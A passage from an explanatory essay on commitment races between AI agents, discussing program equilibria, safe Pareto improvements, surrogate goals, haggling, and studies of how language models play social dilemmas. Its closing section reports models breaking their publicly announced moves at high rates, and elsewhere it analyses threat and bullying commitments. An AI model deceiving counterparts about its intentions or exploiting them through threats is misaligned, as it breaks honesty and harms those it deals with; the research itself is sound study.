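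An updateless agent refuses for a different reason. Its prior gave weight to all the opponents that would have made threats if it had been willing to give in, and it doesn't count past benefits as a debt. Parfit could accept this calculation and still deny that it makes the fatal act rational, just as someone can agree that it was good to be the kind of agent that pays in counterfactual mugging and still refuse to pay after seeing the coin. The failure of deterrence adds no new argument for either side.

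Probabilistic refusal makes the case less extreme. If the threat-fulfiller values life a million times as much as a coconut, refusing slightly more than once in a million times makes the threat unprofitable. The target would almost always hand over the coconut, but about once in a million times it would still have to choose death, so Parfit's question remains. Someone designing an agent in advance doesn't need to answer it, though, because Parfit and Gauthier agree that a useful disposition is worth acquiring.

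### Whether the norm is updatelessness under another name

The norm requires an agent to do something that looks worse under its updated beliefs. Once the responder has received an offer of $4, accepting is worth $4 and refusing is worth nothing, so an agent that considers only what happens next accepts. *Ultimatum game* points out that updateless agents avoid this problem because they can consider how their policy affected the offer even after seeing it. To that extent, following the norm is a form of updatelessness.

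A norm of refusing unfair demands makes an agent logically updateless, at least within bargaining, because the agent sticks to the norm even if it has worked out from the opponent's code that the opponent will press its demand.

But following the norm requires much less than a general theory of logical updatelessness. An agent can find the threshold of one quarter from the payoffs and the fair outcome, without knowing what its opponent would have done if a fixed computation had come out differently. A habit or a value could produce the same behaviour, as it seems to do in people who turn down $2.

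The norm also supplies an idea of fairness, without which updatelessness can make an agent greedy. *Ultimatum game* describes an updateless responder facing a proposer that simulates it and then makes the best offer it can. The responder's best policy is to refuse anything below $9, and the proposer gives in. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto compares agents with different priors to agents with different ideas of fairness, since either difference can make their policies clash.

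No one has derived the norm from a formal decision theory. Yudkowsky has said that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he had no way to derive one from first principles. An agent that calculates for itself may not choose the norm, just as the earlier agent chose Press because it expected most of its opponents to yield. Such an agent would follow the norm only if its designer or its history had committed it to fairness before it calculated, and it would then have a motive to abandon that commitment.

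## Commitments that depend on the other party's

Deter and the norm of refusing unfair demands are conditional commitments, because what they require depends on what the other party has committed to or turns out to be. Other conditional commitments are meant to remove any need to rush, by letting an agent bind itself early and settle the details when it knows more.

The most obvious conditional commitment doesn't work. Two AIs could each demand 60 percent of a resource but promise to back down if they verify that the other has made an incompatible demand. As DiGiovanni points out, each may fear that an opponent who sees this promise will make a high demand and wait for the concession, in which case both drop the promise and make their demands unconditionally.

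### Agreeing on a method before the facts

In the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, a commenter proposed that agents commit to a method of bargaining instead of a demand. When such an agent meets a bargaining partner, the two use everything they know by then to agree on a model of their situation. They then apply a bargaining solution, such as Nash's, to that model. The agent can keep learning for as long as it likes, because the commitment already allows for what it will learn.

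Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes the prize and each side loses 2. Their method is to give each side what it would expect from fighting, plus half of the 4 they save by not fighting. If A would win with probability *p*, A's share is (10*p* − 2) + 2 = 10*p*. A believes *p* is 0.7, and B believes it is 0.4. If they commit now to demands based on these beliefs, A demands 7, B demands 6, and they fight. If they commit to the method instead, they can examine the evidence together when they meet. If they settle on 0.55, A gets 5.5 and B gets 4.5.

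Each agent has to verify that the other is bound by the same method and is honest about its beliefs. If they average their estimates, A can raise its share to 6.5 by claiming that *p* is 0.9. Even if B can read A's beliefs, A gains by avoiding evidence that would lower its estimate, so it still has some motive not to think.

Kokotajlo thought the commitment might be reasonable, but replied that agents could still race over which other commitments to make and when. They would also have to decide early which solutions and which procedures for agreeing on a model to accept, so they could still clash over what is fair. Some otherwise cooperative agents might refuse to agree on a model at all. Several commitments that had once looked good to Kokotajlo had turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to believe this one was safe.

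The commenter suggested an exception for cases where the other party's reasons convince a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that generates and examines arguments. Kokotajlo liked the idea, provided that the module reasoned from general principles and natural points of agreement rather than expected consequences, because reasoning from consequences would lead it to give in to bullies. The commenter agreed that someone should formalise such commitments and check whether they guarantee anything.

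### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and outputs a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 definition, under which a pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The earliest cooperative example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984. Match, a version for Chicken, swerves if the other program is identical to it and otherwise goes straight. Two players who submit Match get 3 each. A player who submits anything else against Match gets at most 1, because Match then goes straight. This equilibrium is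 more stable than the one between two Deter players, because a player who switches from Match to Yield drops from 3 to 1, while a player who switches from Deter to Yield loses nothing.

According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Tennenholtz's program equilibria can produce every individually rational outcome, meaning one in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In Chicken, these outcomes include both drivers swerving, and one going straight while the other swerves. Players may submit programs that ignore their input, so Press against Yield is still an equilibrium. Program games make good outcomes stable, but they don't determine which stable outcome the players will reach.

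Match is also fragile. If two versions of it differ by a single comment, both go straight and crash. Later designs depend less on exact copies. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses provability logic, the approach behind the proof-seeking FairBot. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that proofs of this kind take much less computation than nested simulations. A reviewer of the post doubted this, because searching for proofs is intractable in general and nobody knows how to extend the method far beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

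Simulation can work if it is sure to stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating. If ε is 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

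The same trick works for Deter. Suppose a program swerves with probability 0.05 without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it runs the simulation, and if the opponent goes straight, it goes straight itself with probability 0.3. Two such programs swerve when they meet. Against Press, the program goes straight 28.5 percent of the time, which is still above the 25 percent needed to make pressing unprofitable. The program needs enough computing power to run its opponent's code, but it doesn't have to judge whether ten thousand lines of that code amount to a commitment.

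Players have to choose their programs before the programs read each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Two players' AI assistants are arranging a meeting, and each player prefers a different time. One available program insists on its player's preferred time unless the other program always insists on the opposite one. A player who expects to face this program does best to submit one that never gives way. If both players expect to face it, both submit programs that never give way, and the meeting doesn't happen.

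The equivalent program in Chicken swerves against a program that always goes straight, and goes straight against everything else. Suppose the opponent submits this program with probability *q* and Press otherwise. Press is then worth 4*q*, Yield is worth 1, and the conditional program is worth 1 − *q*, because two copies of it crash. A player who puts *q* above one quarter therefore prefers Press to the other two. Two such players will crash, because although each program can read that the other always goes straight, Press contains no instruction to swerve in response.

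### Keeping the demands and replacing the fight

Agents that can't agree on a fair outcome may still agree to make their conflicts less damaging. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever demands they would have made. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert or let the other country have it. By default, both countries raise armies, because an unarmed country would be invaded. If both delegates then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

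The countries instead instruct their delegates to raise no army and to enforce any demand only by sending the country's leader. If both leaders turn up, no war follows, but each country pays its delegate as if this outcome were as bad as war. The delegates therefore face the same incentives as before and should make the same demands.

| Delegates' choices | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the agreement |
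|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second gives way | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the delegates play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each makes the demand a quarter of the time. They clash one time in sixteen, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The agreement never leaves either country worse off, so the countries don't need to know how often their delegates will clash.

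The delegates must be paid as if a clash between them were a real war. Suppose that without the agreement, the first country's delegate would have demanded the desert and the second's would have given way, for payoffs of 2 and 0. If the second delegate knew that a clash was harmless, it would also demand the desert. The first country would then get only 1, which would give it good reason to reject the agreement.

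Each country must be able to see the other's instructions and know that they are binding. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other has issued the matching instructions. Otherwise, a country could keep its army and get 5 from an unarmed neighbour, which would get −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the delegates never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs.

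The method can't improve every game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study agreements in which players first play a symbolic version of a game, for example by writing their moves on slips of paper, then take real actions that depend on the result. They prove a theorem about when such agreements exist if the players can also pay each other, and it rules one out for Chicken with the payoffs used here. Both drivers swerving gives the largest total, so the agreement can't raise one driver's 3 without lowering the other's. To preserve the structure of the game, it can only shift or rescale each driver's payoffs uniformly, and any such change that keeps the 3 and raises the payoffs below it also lowers the 4.

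The drivers can get round this by selling a bet to an outsider. They agree to swerve in reality whatever happens on paper, which gives them a total of 6. They then make payments so that each ends up with what the symbolic game would have given, and the outsider receives the rest. That is 6 after a symbolic crash, 1 if only one driver went straight, and nothing if both swerved. If the outsider expects each driver to go straight half the time, the bet is worth

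1/4 × 6 + 1/2 × 1 = 2.

The drivers sell it for 2 and take 1 each. If the outsider is right about how they play, their average payoff rises from 2 to 3, as much as they would get by always swerving.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this result holds generally if the outsider pays the bet's full expected value and the sale doesn't affect how the players play. To ensure the second condition, they assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the buyer can't influence play, and that the players learn nothing about each other from the price. A commitment race can violate the first assumption, because one of the drivers may already have committed to Press by the time a buyer appears.

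The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games, 50,000 at each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments greatly increased the number of games with a safe improvement. It also tended to make the choice between improvements harder to settle, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

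### Whether agents would take part

DiGiovanni and colleagues bring safe improvements into program games by having each player submit a renegotiation program. The program contains a default program and a proposal for replacing bad outcomes, and it works as follows:

1. It checks whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what would happen if both sides played their defaults.
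3. If that outcome is wasteful, it compares the two proposals for replacing it.
4. If the proposals match, it plays its part in the better outcome. Otherwise, it plays its default.

If two players adopt such programs with the same proposal and keep the defaults they would have submitted anyway, neither can end up worse off. But they choose separately, so each must want to adopt one. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by doing so if players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

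The proposals still have to match, which could reproduce the original bargaining problem. In a more flexible version, each program offers a set of acceptable outcomes that can depend on the other's set, and a fixed rule picks from the outcomes acceptable to both. The main theorem guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes include (4, 1) and (1, 4), so two drivers who would otherwise have crashed are each guaranteed at least 1, the payoff from giving way completely.

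The theorem assumes that players can choose from a continuous range of outcomes. It also assumes that the rule for picking among mutually acceptable outcomes never picks something worse when the set is enlarged with outcomes that are at least as good for everyone. Players must be certain that nobody will punish them for using such a program or for adding the fallback outcomes to their set, but they don't need accurate beliefs about which programs their opponents will submit. Under the same assumptions, players may get no more than the guarantee, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

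An agent that expects this protection may become more aggressive. Suppose every crash in Chicken is replaced by a payoff of 1 each. Press now gets 4 against Yield and 1 against another Press, while Yield gets 3 and 1 against the same opponents, so pressing is never worse than yielding. Against Deter, Press averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, more than the 3 from swerving. If everyone responds by pressing, everyone gets 1, less than the average of 2 in ordinary Chicken without commitments.

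On the other hand, a driver facing Press now gets 1 whether it swerves or goes straight, so refusing to give way no longer lowers its payoff. Deter can therefore go straight more often, and doing so with any probability above one third makes pressing unprofitable again. A norm of refusing unfair demands may work well together with less harmful crashes, since the norm's weakness was that crashes lowered the deterrers' own payoffs. But the deterrers must know that the protection exists and adjust their probabilities before they meet a presser.

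DiGiovanni discusses two conditions meant to prevent such aggression. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand it would have made if its opponent had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known about the refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not its opponent takes part meets the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known its opponent would refuse. It is unclear which condition agents would insist on. DiGiovanni also says the algorithm behind the main theorem needs reworking because offering the fallback unconditionally invites exploitation.

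An agent may be able to make threats against it less harmful by adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives others something harmless to threaten. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent meets her demand. Bob makes the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself, and Bob loses nothing if she burns it.

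Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether the models responded to both the same way. Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked much worse than fine-tuning the model. A three-step procedure worked about as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects. The model first checks for a threat against the surrogate goal, then translates it into the ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation in a fresh context that need not mention surrogate goals. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which was already several generations old.

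Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about the surrogate goal. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. If Bob's agent decides how stubborn to be before it makes threats harmless, it may have chosen to be more stubborn than it would have risked otherwise.

### A delay before commitments bind

The boomerang protocol gives agents time to withdraw commitments they made in haste. It relies on a shared system, perhaps a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment. Every commitment is provisional for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent sends the system an encoded decision on whether to withdraw, and reveals the decision afterwards. This decision may depend on another agent's decision only if that agent's commitment becomes binding first.

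Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other and commitments stay provisional for one minute. Alice commits to going straight one second after the start. Bob hasn't seen this and makes the same commitment a second later. In an ordinary race they would crash. Here, Alice's commitment becomes binding first, so her decision whether to withdraw can't depend on Bob's, but Bob can decide to withdraw unless she does. If she doesn't withdraw, she gets 4 and Bob gets 1.

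Another rule lets them improve on this result. Bob can offer to swerve and pay Alice 1.2 if she also swerves, giving her 4.2 and him 1.8. Alice needs to know that Bob will keep his word once she has withdrawn, so Bob can permit her decision to depend on his new commitment, even though that commitment becomes binding later.

Alice could try to end the delay by convincing Bob that she has already decided. The protocol discourages this by letting anyone who learns an agent's decision early cancel that agent's commitment, so Bob could cancel Alice's if she told him. But she could announce her decision publicly and pay a reliable intermediary to encode and submit it, so that nobody else has the proof needed to cancel it. Bob might also go straight anyway, to build a reputation for ruthlessness or because he hopes Alice will back down.

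The protocol is meant to leave just one race, at the beginning, and Alice's reward for winning it is 4 instead of 1. The protocol also works only if agents find it hard to commit outside it. A driver whose ten thousand lines of code always lead to going straight doesn't need to publish a commitment, and an opponent that reads the code will see the commitment there. The system can record the order of commitments by the clock, but it can't control their order in logical time.

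### What each device requires

| Device | What the parties must be able to verify | What they still choose early |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared method** | That the other is bound by the method and honest about its beliefs | Which solutions and procedures to accept |
| **Program game** | The other's source code | Which program to submit |
| **Safe Pareto improvement** | The other's instructions, program or goals | What to demand, and whether to take part |
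| **Boomerang protocol** | The order of commitments, and that nobody has committed elsewhere | When to publish a commitment |

Readable source code is the most demanding of these requirements, and safe improvements don't always need it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) builds these improvements from commitments that others can check afterwards. Such commitments need a court or some other way to penalize violations. Renegotiation programs don't need a court because they carry out the agreement themselves, but a player has to be confident that its opponents won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

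The shared method and the boomerang protocol don't need logical counterfactuals, since the first uses the agents' actual beliefs and the second uses a record of actual events. Program games mostly avoid them too. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) treats a program as a function from the opponent's program to a move, so a player can find out how a program responds to Press by running it.

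The difficulty returns when a player asks which program its opponent would have submitted if the player had chosen differently. The definition of program equilibrium holds the opponent's program fixed. This is reasonable if the two players choose independently, but a player who can predict the other's choice may adjust to it. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* notes that programs in Tennenholtz's theory can read each other as they actually are, whereas its own theory requires players to be transparent to each other in every possible world.

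DiGiovanni lists verifiable logical counterfactuals among the assumptions behind the results on renegotiation. Unless an agent can check how its opponent's commitment would have responded to other commitments, it may worry that the opponent will exploit its offer. The agent can check this by running tests if the opponent is a short program, but this is much harder if the opponent is a large AI system whose commitments depend on all of its reasoning. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might avoid the problem, since others would only need to verify that the AI's goals had changed.

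Participation independence is harder to verify when one agent commits before the other. If the two submit programs independently, neither agent's demand can depend on whether the other takes part. But when one has already predicted that the other will take part, verification requires establishing what it would have demanded if it had predicted a refusal, and running the program it submitted won't show this.

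## Whether capable agents would converge on compatible policies

Program games, safe Pareto improvements and norms of fairness all still require agents to make some choices before they know much about one another. Committing early will do little harm if capable agents tend to choose compatible demands and standards. Otherwise, greater intelligence may only give them better-defended commitments that still clash. Writers on commitment races disagree more about whether capable agents would choose compatibly than about any other part of the problem.

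### Why capable agents might agree

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a commitment. He devised timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents with full knowledge of each other would have to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends similar suspicion of a theory that implies that whoever commits first takes $9 out of $10, and would look for a mistake in it, especially if the winner is the agent that can compute less. He told Soto that capable agents would not reward each other for trying to be one level more sophisticated. These arguments are a good reason to keep looking for a solution, though Yudkowsky accepts that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve.

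Kokotajlo's moderate optimism depends more on where agents come from. The most dangerous agents in a race choose purely by expected consequences, and he thinks few agents will start out that way unless someone builds them to. People and other evolved creatures have defences against exploitation, such as a willingness to fight bullies even at a loss to themselves, and AI systems may pick up similar habits. Some human cultures let anyone swear a binding oath and took status away from anyone who broke it, so history contains evidence about which ideas of fairness let different people live together. An agent that does choose purely by consequences, and understands commitment races, also has a motive to become a different kind of agent.

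Bullying becomes less effective as more agents have such defences. Suppose that a share *w* of opponents in Chicken are best-responders, and that the rest swerve against anyone who swerves but go straight half the time against a driver who presses. Press has an expected payoff of 4*w* + 2(1 − *w*), while Deter gets 3 against every opponent. Press therefore does better than Deter only if more than half of opponents are best-responders.

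Kokotajlo also sketched an agent that maximises expected utility but has a built-in constraint against being exploited. It runs a classifier on every situation it imagines and avoids acts that the classifier labels as giving in to exploitation. Opponents might search for forms of exploitation that the classifier misses. The agent could treat anything that looks like the product of such a search as exploitation, but a classifier that broad might also lead it to reject honest offers. If the agent postponed detailed thought about its adversaries, as he has also suggested, it would have time to improve the classifier first.

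He expects AI systems with human levels of social competence to talk things over, fight occasionally, and eventually set up norms and a stable government. He calls this by far the most likely outcome but still considers the risk unacceptably high. Choosing purely by consequences works well in many single-agent settings, so a young AI might learn to do it and get caught in a commitment race before it learns anything better.

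### Why differences might last

Wei Dai is less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. Dai has worked on the problem intermittently since 2009 with little progress, and thinks others have got stuck in roughly the same place. Agents may be able to do no better than race as cleverly as possible while limiting the damage, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Dai also doubts that human experience helps much. People give in to empty threats of hellfire, and governments negotiate with terrorists, so an AI that learns from people or defers to them may be just as easy to exploit. Kokotajlo replied that human societies mostly function anyway, but he shares Dai's concern that future threats will be unlike anything people have faced.

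Kokotajlo suspects that most humans would do better than any simple algorithm resembling today's decision theories when interacting with many different kinds of agents. If so, agents can't reach agreement by each deriving the same correct theory. They would need to have learned similar lessons, which is more plausible for agents with a common history than for agents from different civilisations.

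DiGiovanni objects to both Kokotajlo's constraint and the norm of refusing unfair demands on the grounds that aggressive agents can bind themselves for the same reason. Kokotajlo replies that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, because exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. DiGiovanni agrees, but points out that an opponent that had good reason to commit to a threat beforehand may still carry it out. Both expect such commitments to be rare. DiGiovanni thinks an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose to make one, but is unsure what AIs with the wrong goals might want.

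DiGiovanni also doubts that skill at other problems carries over to commitment races. An AI could be excellent at planning and at getting groups to cooperate without having thought about these races. AIs may never agree on a single correct decision theory, or may agree only after making the decisions that matter. DiGiovanni would therefore leave most of the choice of bargaining strategy to later, more capable AIs, and focus on putting safe Pareto improvements in place before then.

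Soto questions the general expectation that superintelligences will solve problems that look impossible to us. That expectation is reasonable for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but less so for tasks that get harder as the players improve, such as beating a copy of yourself. Soto thinks coordination is more like playing the copy. More capable agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but they can also find cleverer ways to take slightly more than their share. Capability helps only if cooperation improves faster than cheating, and Soto sees no reason to assume it will.

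In 2024 Soto considered whether most superintelligences would settle on the same high, well-defined degree of updatelessness, all be able to step behind roughly the same veil of ignorance, and easily coordinate on efficient outcomes when they met, without falling into commitment races. Soto denied that this was very likely, meaning more than 80 percent, and personally put it below 50 percent. Soto later said that the claim about coordination, which matters most for commitment races, might be one of the most likely of these, so the estimate is less pessimistic about races than it first appears.

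Even agents behind the same veil of ignorance may choose a policy that leads to crashes. One commenter pointed out that they might favour aggression if some of them will turn out to be powerful and have unusual values. Suppose half of all drivers get 10 instead of 4 for going straight when the other driver swerves. Drivers can't tell which kind they are facing and have no shared signal. If everyone always swerves, the average payoff is 3. The best policy from behind the veil is for drivers with more to gain to go straight five times in eight and for the others to always swerve. This raises the average to about 3.8, but about one encounter in ten ends in a crash.

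### Lowering demands step by step

The most developed proposal for how differing agents might reach agreement is the haggling approach mentioned earlier, which the AI-alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described as infra-Bayesian haggling in the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world. Such an agent judges a policy by the payoff it guarantees whatever the missing parts turn out to be. When haggling, each agent starts with its most optimistic hypothesis and lowers its demand each time a hypothesis fails. Once some group can guarantee what its members demand, they fix their strategies, and the remaining agents keep haggling until another group forms.

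No agent ends up with less than it could have guaranteed alone. In a simplified version of Chicken, suppose both drivers begin by demanding a payoff of 4 and lower their demands at the same steady rate. They reach 3 together and both swerve. If one driver lowers its demand twice as fast, they reach agreement when that driver demands 2.5 and the other demands 3.25. They can achieve these payoffs by both swerving in three rounds out of four and letting the driver who conceded more slowly go straight alone in the fourth. Kosoy notes that agents can use the round number instead of a shared coin, and that in a single encounter a step in logical time could serve the same purpose.

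For two players, Kosoy's condition for an efficient outcome is that both take about the same time to lower their demands from their best possible payoff to the payoff they can guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a large enough difference in speed leads to mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Each player can guarantee 0 by defecting, so demands fall from 2 towards 0. If one player reaches 0 while the other still demands more than 1.5, no combination of moves satisfies both. The quicker player settles on defecting, and the slower one's best response is then to defect too. At steady rates, this happens if one player lowers its demands more than four times as fast as the other.

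A mismatch does less damage in Chicken. The quicker driver guarantees itself a payoff of 1 by swerving, and the slower driver's best reply is to go straight, so the result is unfair but nobody crashes.

The main claim that Kosoy withdrew was that infra-Bayesian agents converge to efficient outcomes in general. In her corrected account of a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, identical hagglers all cooperate. If one is much slower than the other two, those two may cooperate while it defects. If all three lower their demands on very different timescales, all may defect. She had also not yet found natural conditions under which a learning algorithm haggles at all, and one standard guarantee of good learning was not enough.

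Agents also have a reason to haggle slowly, because the slower one gets more. Kosoy compared the choice between hard and soft haggling to Chicken, where hard haggling corresponds to going straight. But unlike two agents that play Press, two equally hard hagglers eventually agree. If agents could be confident that others haggled at a similar pace, haggling would be a real improvement on fixed demands.

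An agent's pace depends partly on its prior, and Kosoy believes there is no uniquely correct prior. She argues that no decision theory can do best against every opponent. If an ideal theory always gave a single outcome, two agents using it would do equally well against each other in Chicken, while a rock would do better against either of them. She expects agents to do well in the kinds of worlds that their prior makes likely. For AI systems, she suggests learning the user's prior and adding some intuitive measure of simplicity, and expects different reasonable measures to give similar results. Dai was not persuaded that the problem was close to solved, and said it would be unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary.

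### Demands that overlap a little

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* relies on capable agents guessing each other's demands well. Each side commits to a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. It also commits to a graduated punishment in case the demands overlap. Suppose both sides demand 51 percent. Each then destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent, plus another half a percent of the pie for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. If *x* is the share each side ends up with,

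*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*),

so *x* is 47, and the disagreement wastes 6 percent of the pie. Without the additional punishment, a side could demand 70 percent at no risk to itself, since it would keep 49 percent if the other side resisted and 70 percent if it didn't.

The arrangement works much less well for larger disagreements. Under the same rule, if both sides demand *D* percent, each gets 200 − 3*D* percent. If both demand 60 percent, each gets 20 percent, and if both demand two thirds, each gets nothing. The agents therefore still need similar ideas of a reasonable share before they look at each other.

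On 13 April 2025, the post's author gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, having become less sure that agents could avoid accidentally imagining each other in too much detail. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that had made itself immovable before it could have known about the exception. This avoids a fight without encouraging such opponents, because they committed without knowing about the exception. But if enough agents add it, opponents that commit early and in ignorance win after all. A commenter had already argued that agents would learn to suspect everything that looked immovable and punish the decision that had made it so. The author now thought this might be a better account of why races end fairly, but was less certain that they do. The revised post still defended graduated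 punishment as a way to stop small overlaps from becoming disasters.

### What selection might favour

Agents could also become alike because training or competition eliminates those that do badly. It is unclear whether such selection would favour agents that update or agents that don't, as the earlier comparison with gamblers showed. Soto thinks a superintelligence's decision theory may depend largely on the details of its training.

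*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes one way training can affect it. Researchers trained Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score well. The model played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself, with the same payoffs as in the haggling example. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each answer by its average score against the other 15. They then reinforced each answer according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average.

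Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator averages −0.07 and each defector 1.07, against a group average of 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. Yet each answer would have scored 1 if all 16 had cooperated and 0 if all had defected. A grade based on the group's total would have favoured cooperation. Similarly, in Dai's mixed population, where nobody can tell who follows causal decision theory, defectors would always earn 1 more than cooperators with these payoffs. Selection within the population would then favour defectors even as everyone's payoff fell.

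After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. The researchers also used DTBench, a set of questions about problems in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents will do. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes. On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to only with causal decision theory, and two changed the other way.

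The researchers think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models in this exact way, and they don't know how strong the effect would be in more varied training or whether later training would reverse it. The experiment also doesn't test updatelessness, because under both theories the agent normally updates on what it learns. The experiment does matter for the case where two agents with the same prior both choose Deter, because the argument for that case requires each agent to treat its opponent's choice as varying with its own, and this training made Kimi less inclined to do so.

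### What language models say about decision theory

Leading models increasingly agree when asked about decision theory in the abstract. Newcomb's problem is like the earlier problem with two open boxes, except that the box for the large prize is closed. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) reports that the major models take only the closed box, and recounts earlier work in which more generally capable models were more likely to do so. In the research on Kimi, the newer models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as correct in all 100 answers.

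This is some evidence for convergence, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may be weak evidence about agents with different origins. Attitude scores can also mislead. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses a DTBench question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer if it notices that a training program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with causal decision theory. Answering "no" counts as agreeing with causal decision theory, though someone who rejects the theory could easily give that answer.

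### How language models play

Models that give similar answers about decision theory may still play differently. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. Information about the opponent can change this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their opponent was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten decisions at each level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, six of the models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a similarity of 80 percent, but never at higher levels.

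Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for similar agents. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that its opponent will make the same change with probability *b*. Suppose both drivers in Chicken always swerve, and one considers going straight with probability *p*. It expects

3 + (1 − 2*b*)*p* − 2*bp*².

If *b* is at least one half, no value of *p* above zero improves on 3, so mutual swerving is stable. Similarity could therefore sustain mutual swerving without any commitments, if the agents measure it correctly and reason this way. In the experiments, similarity scores affected play in Chicken mostly when they were low. However, Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise, so an opponent might win their cooperation by falsely claiming to be similar.

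In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves. But different model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so they don't seem to share an idea of what rationality requires.

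Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, studied agents that influence each other without communication or any other causal contact. In a comment on related work, Chan warned that a model might be exploited if it simply expects other models to reason as it does. To cooperate safely with a different model, it may need quite advanced abilities to predict that model.

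*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models treat one another's stated intentions. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent planned privately, publicly announced a move, and then chose its actual move. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which have more capable successors. None was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude never broke its word in one game and broke it 61.9 percent of the time in another, while Llama's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent across the games.

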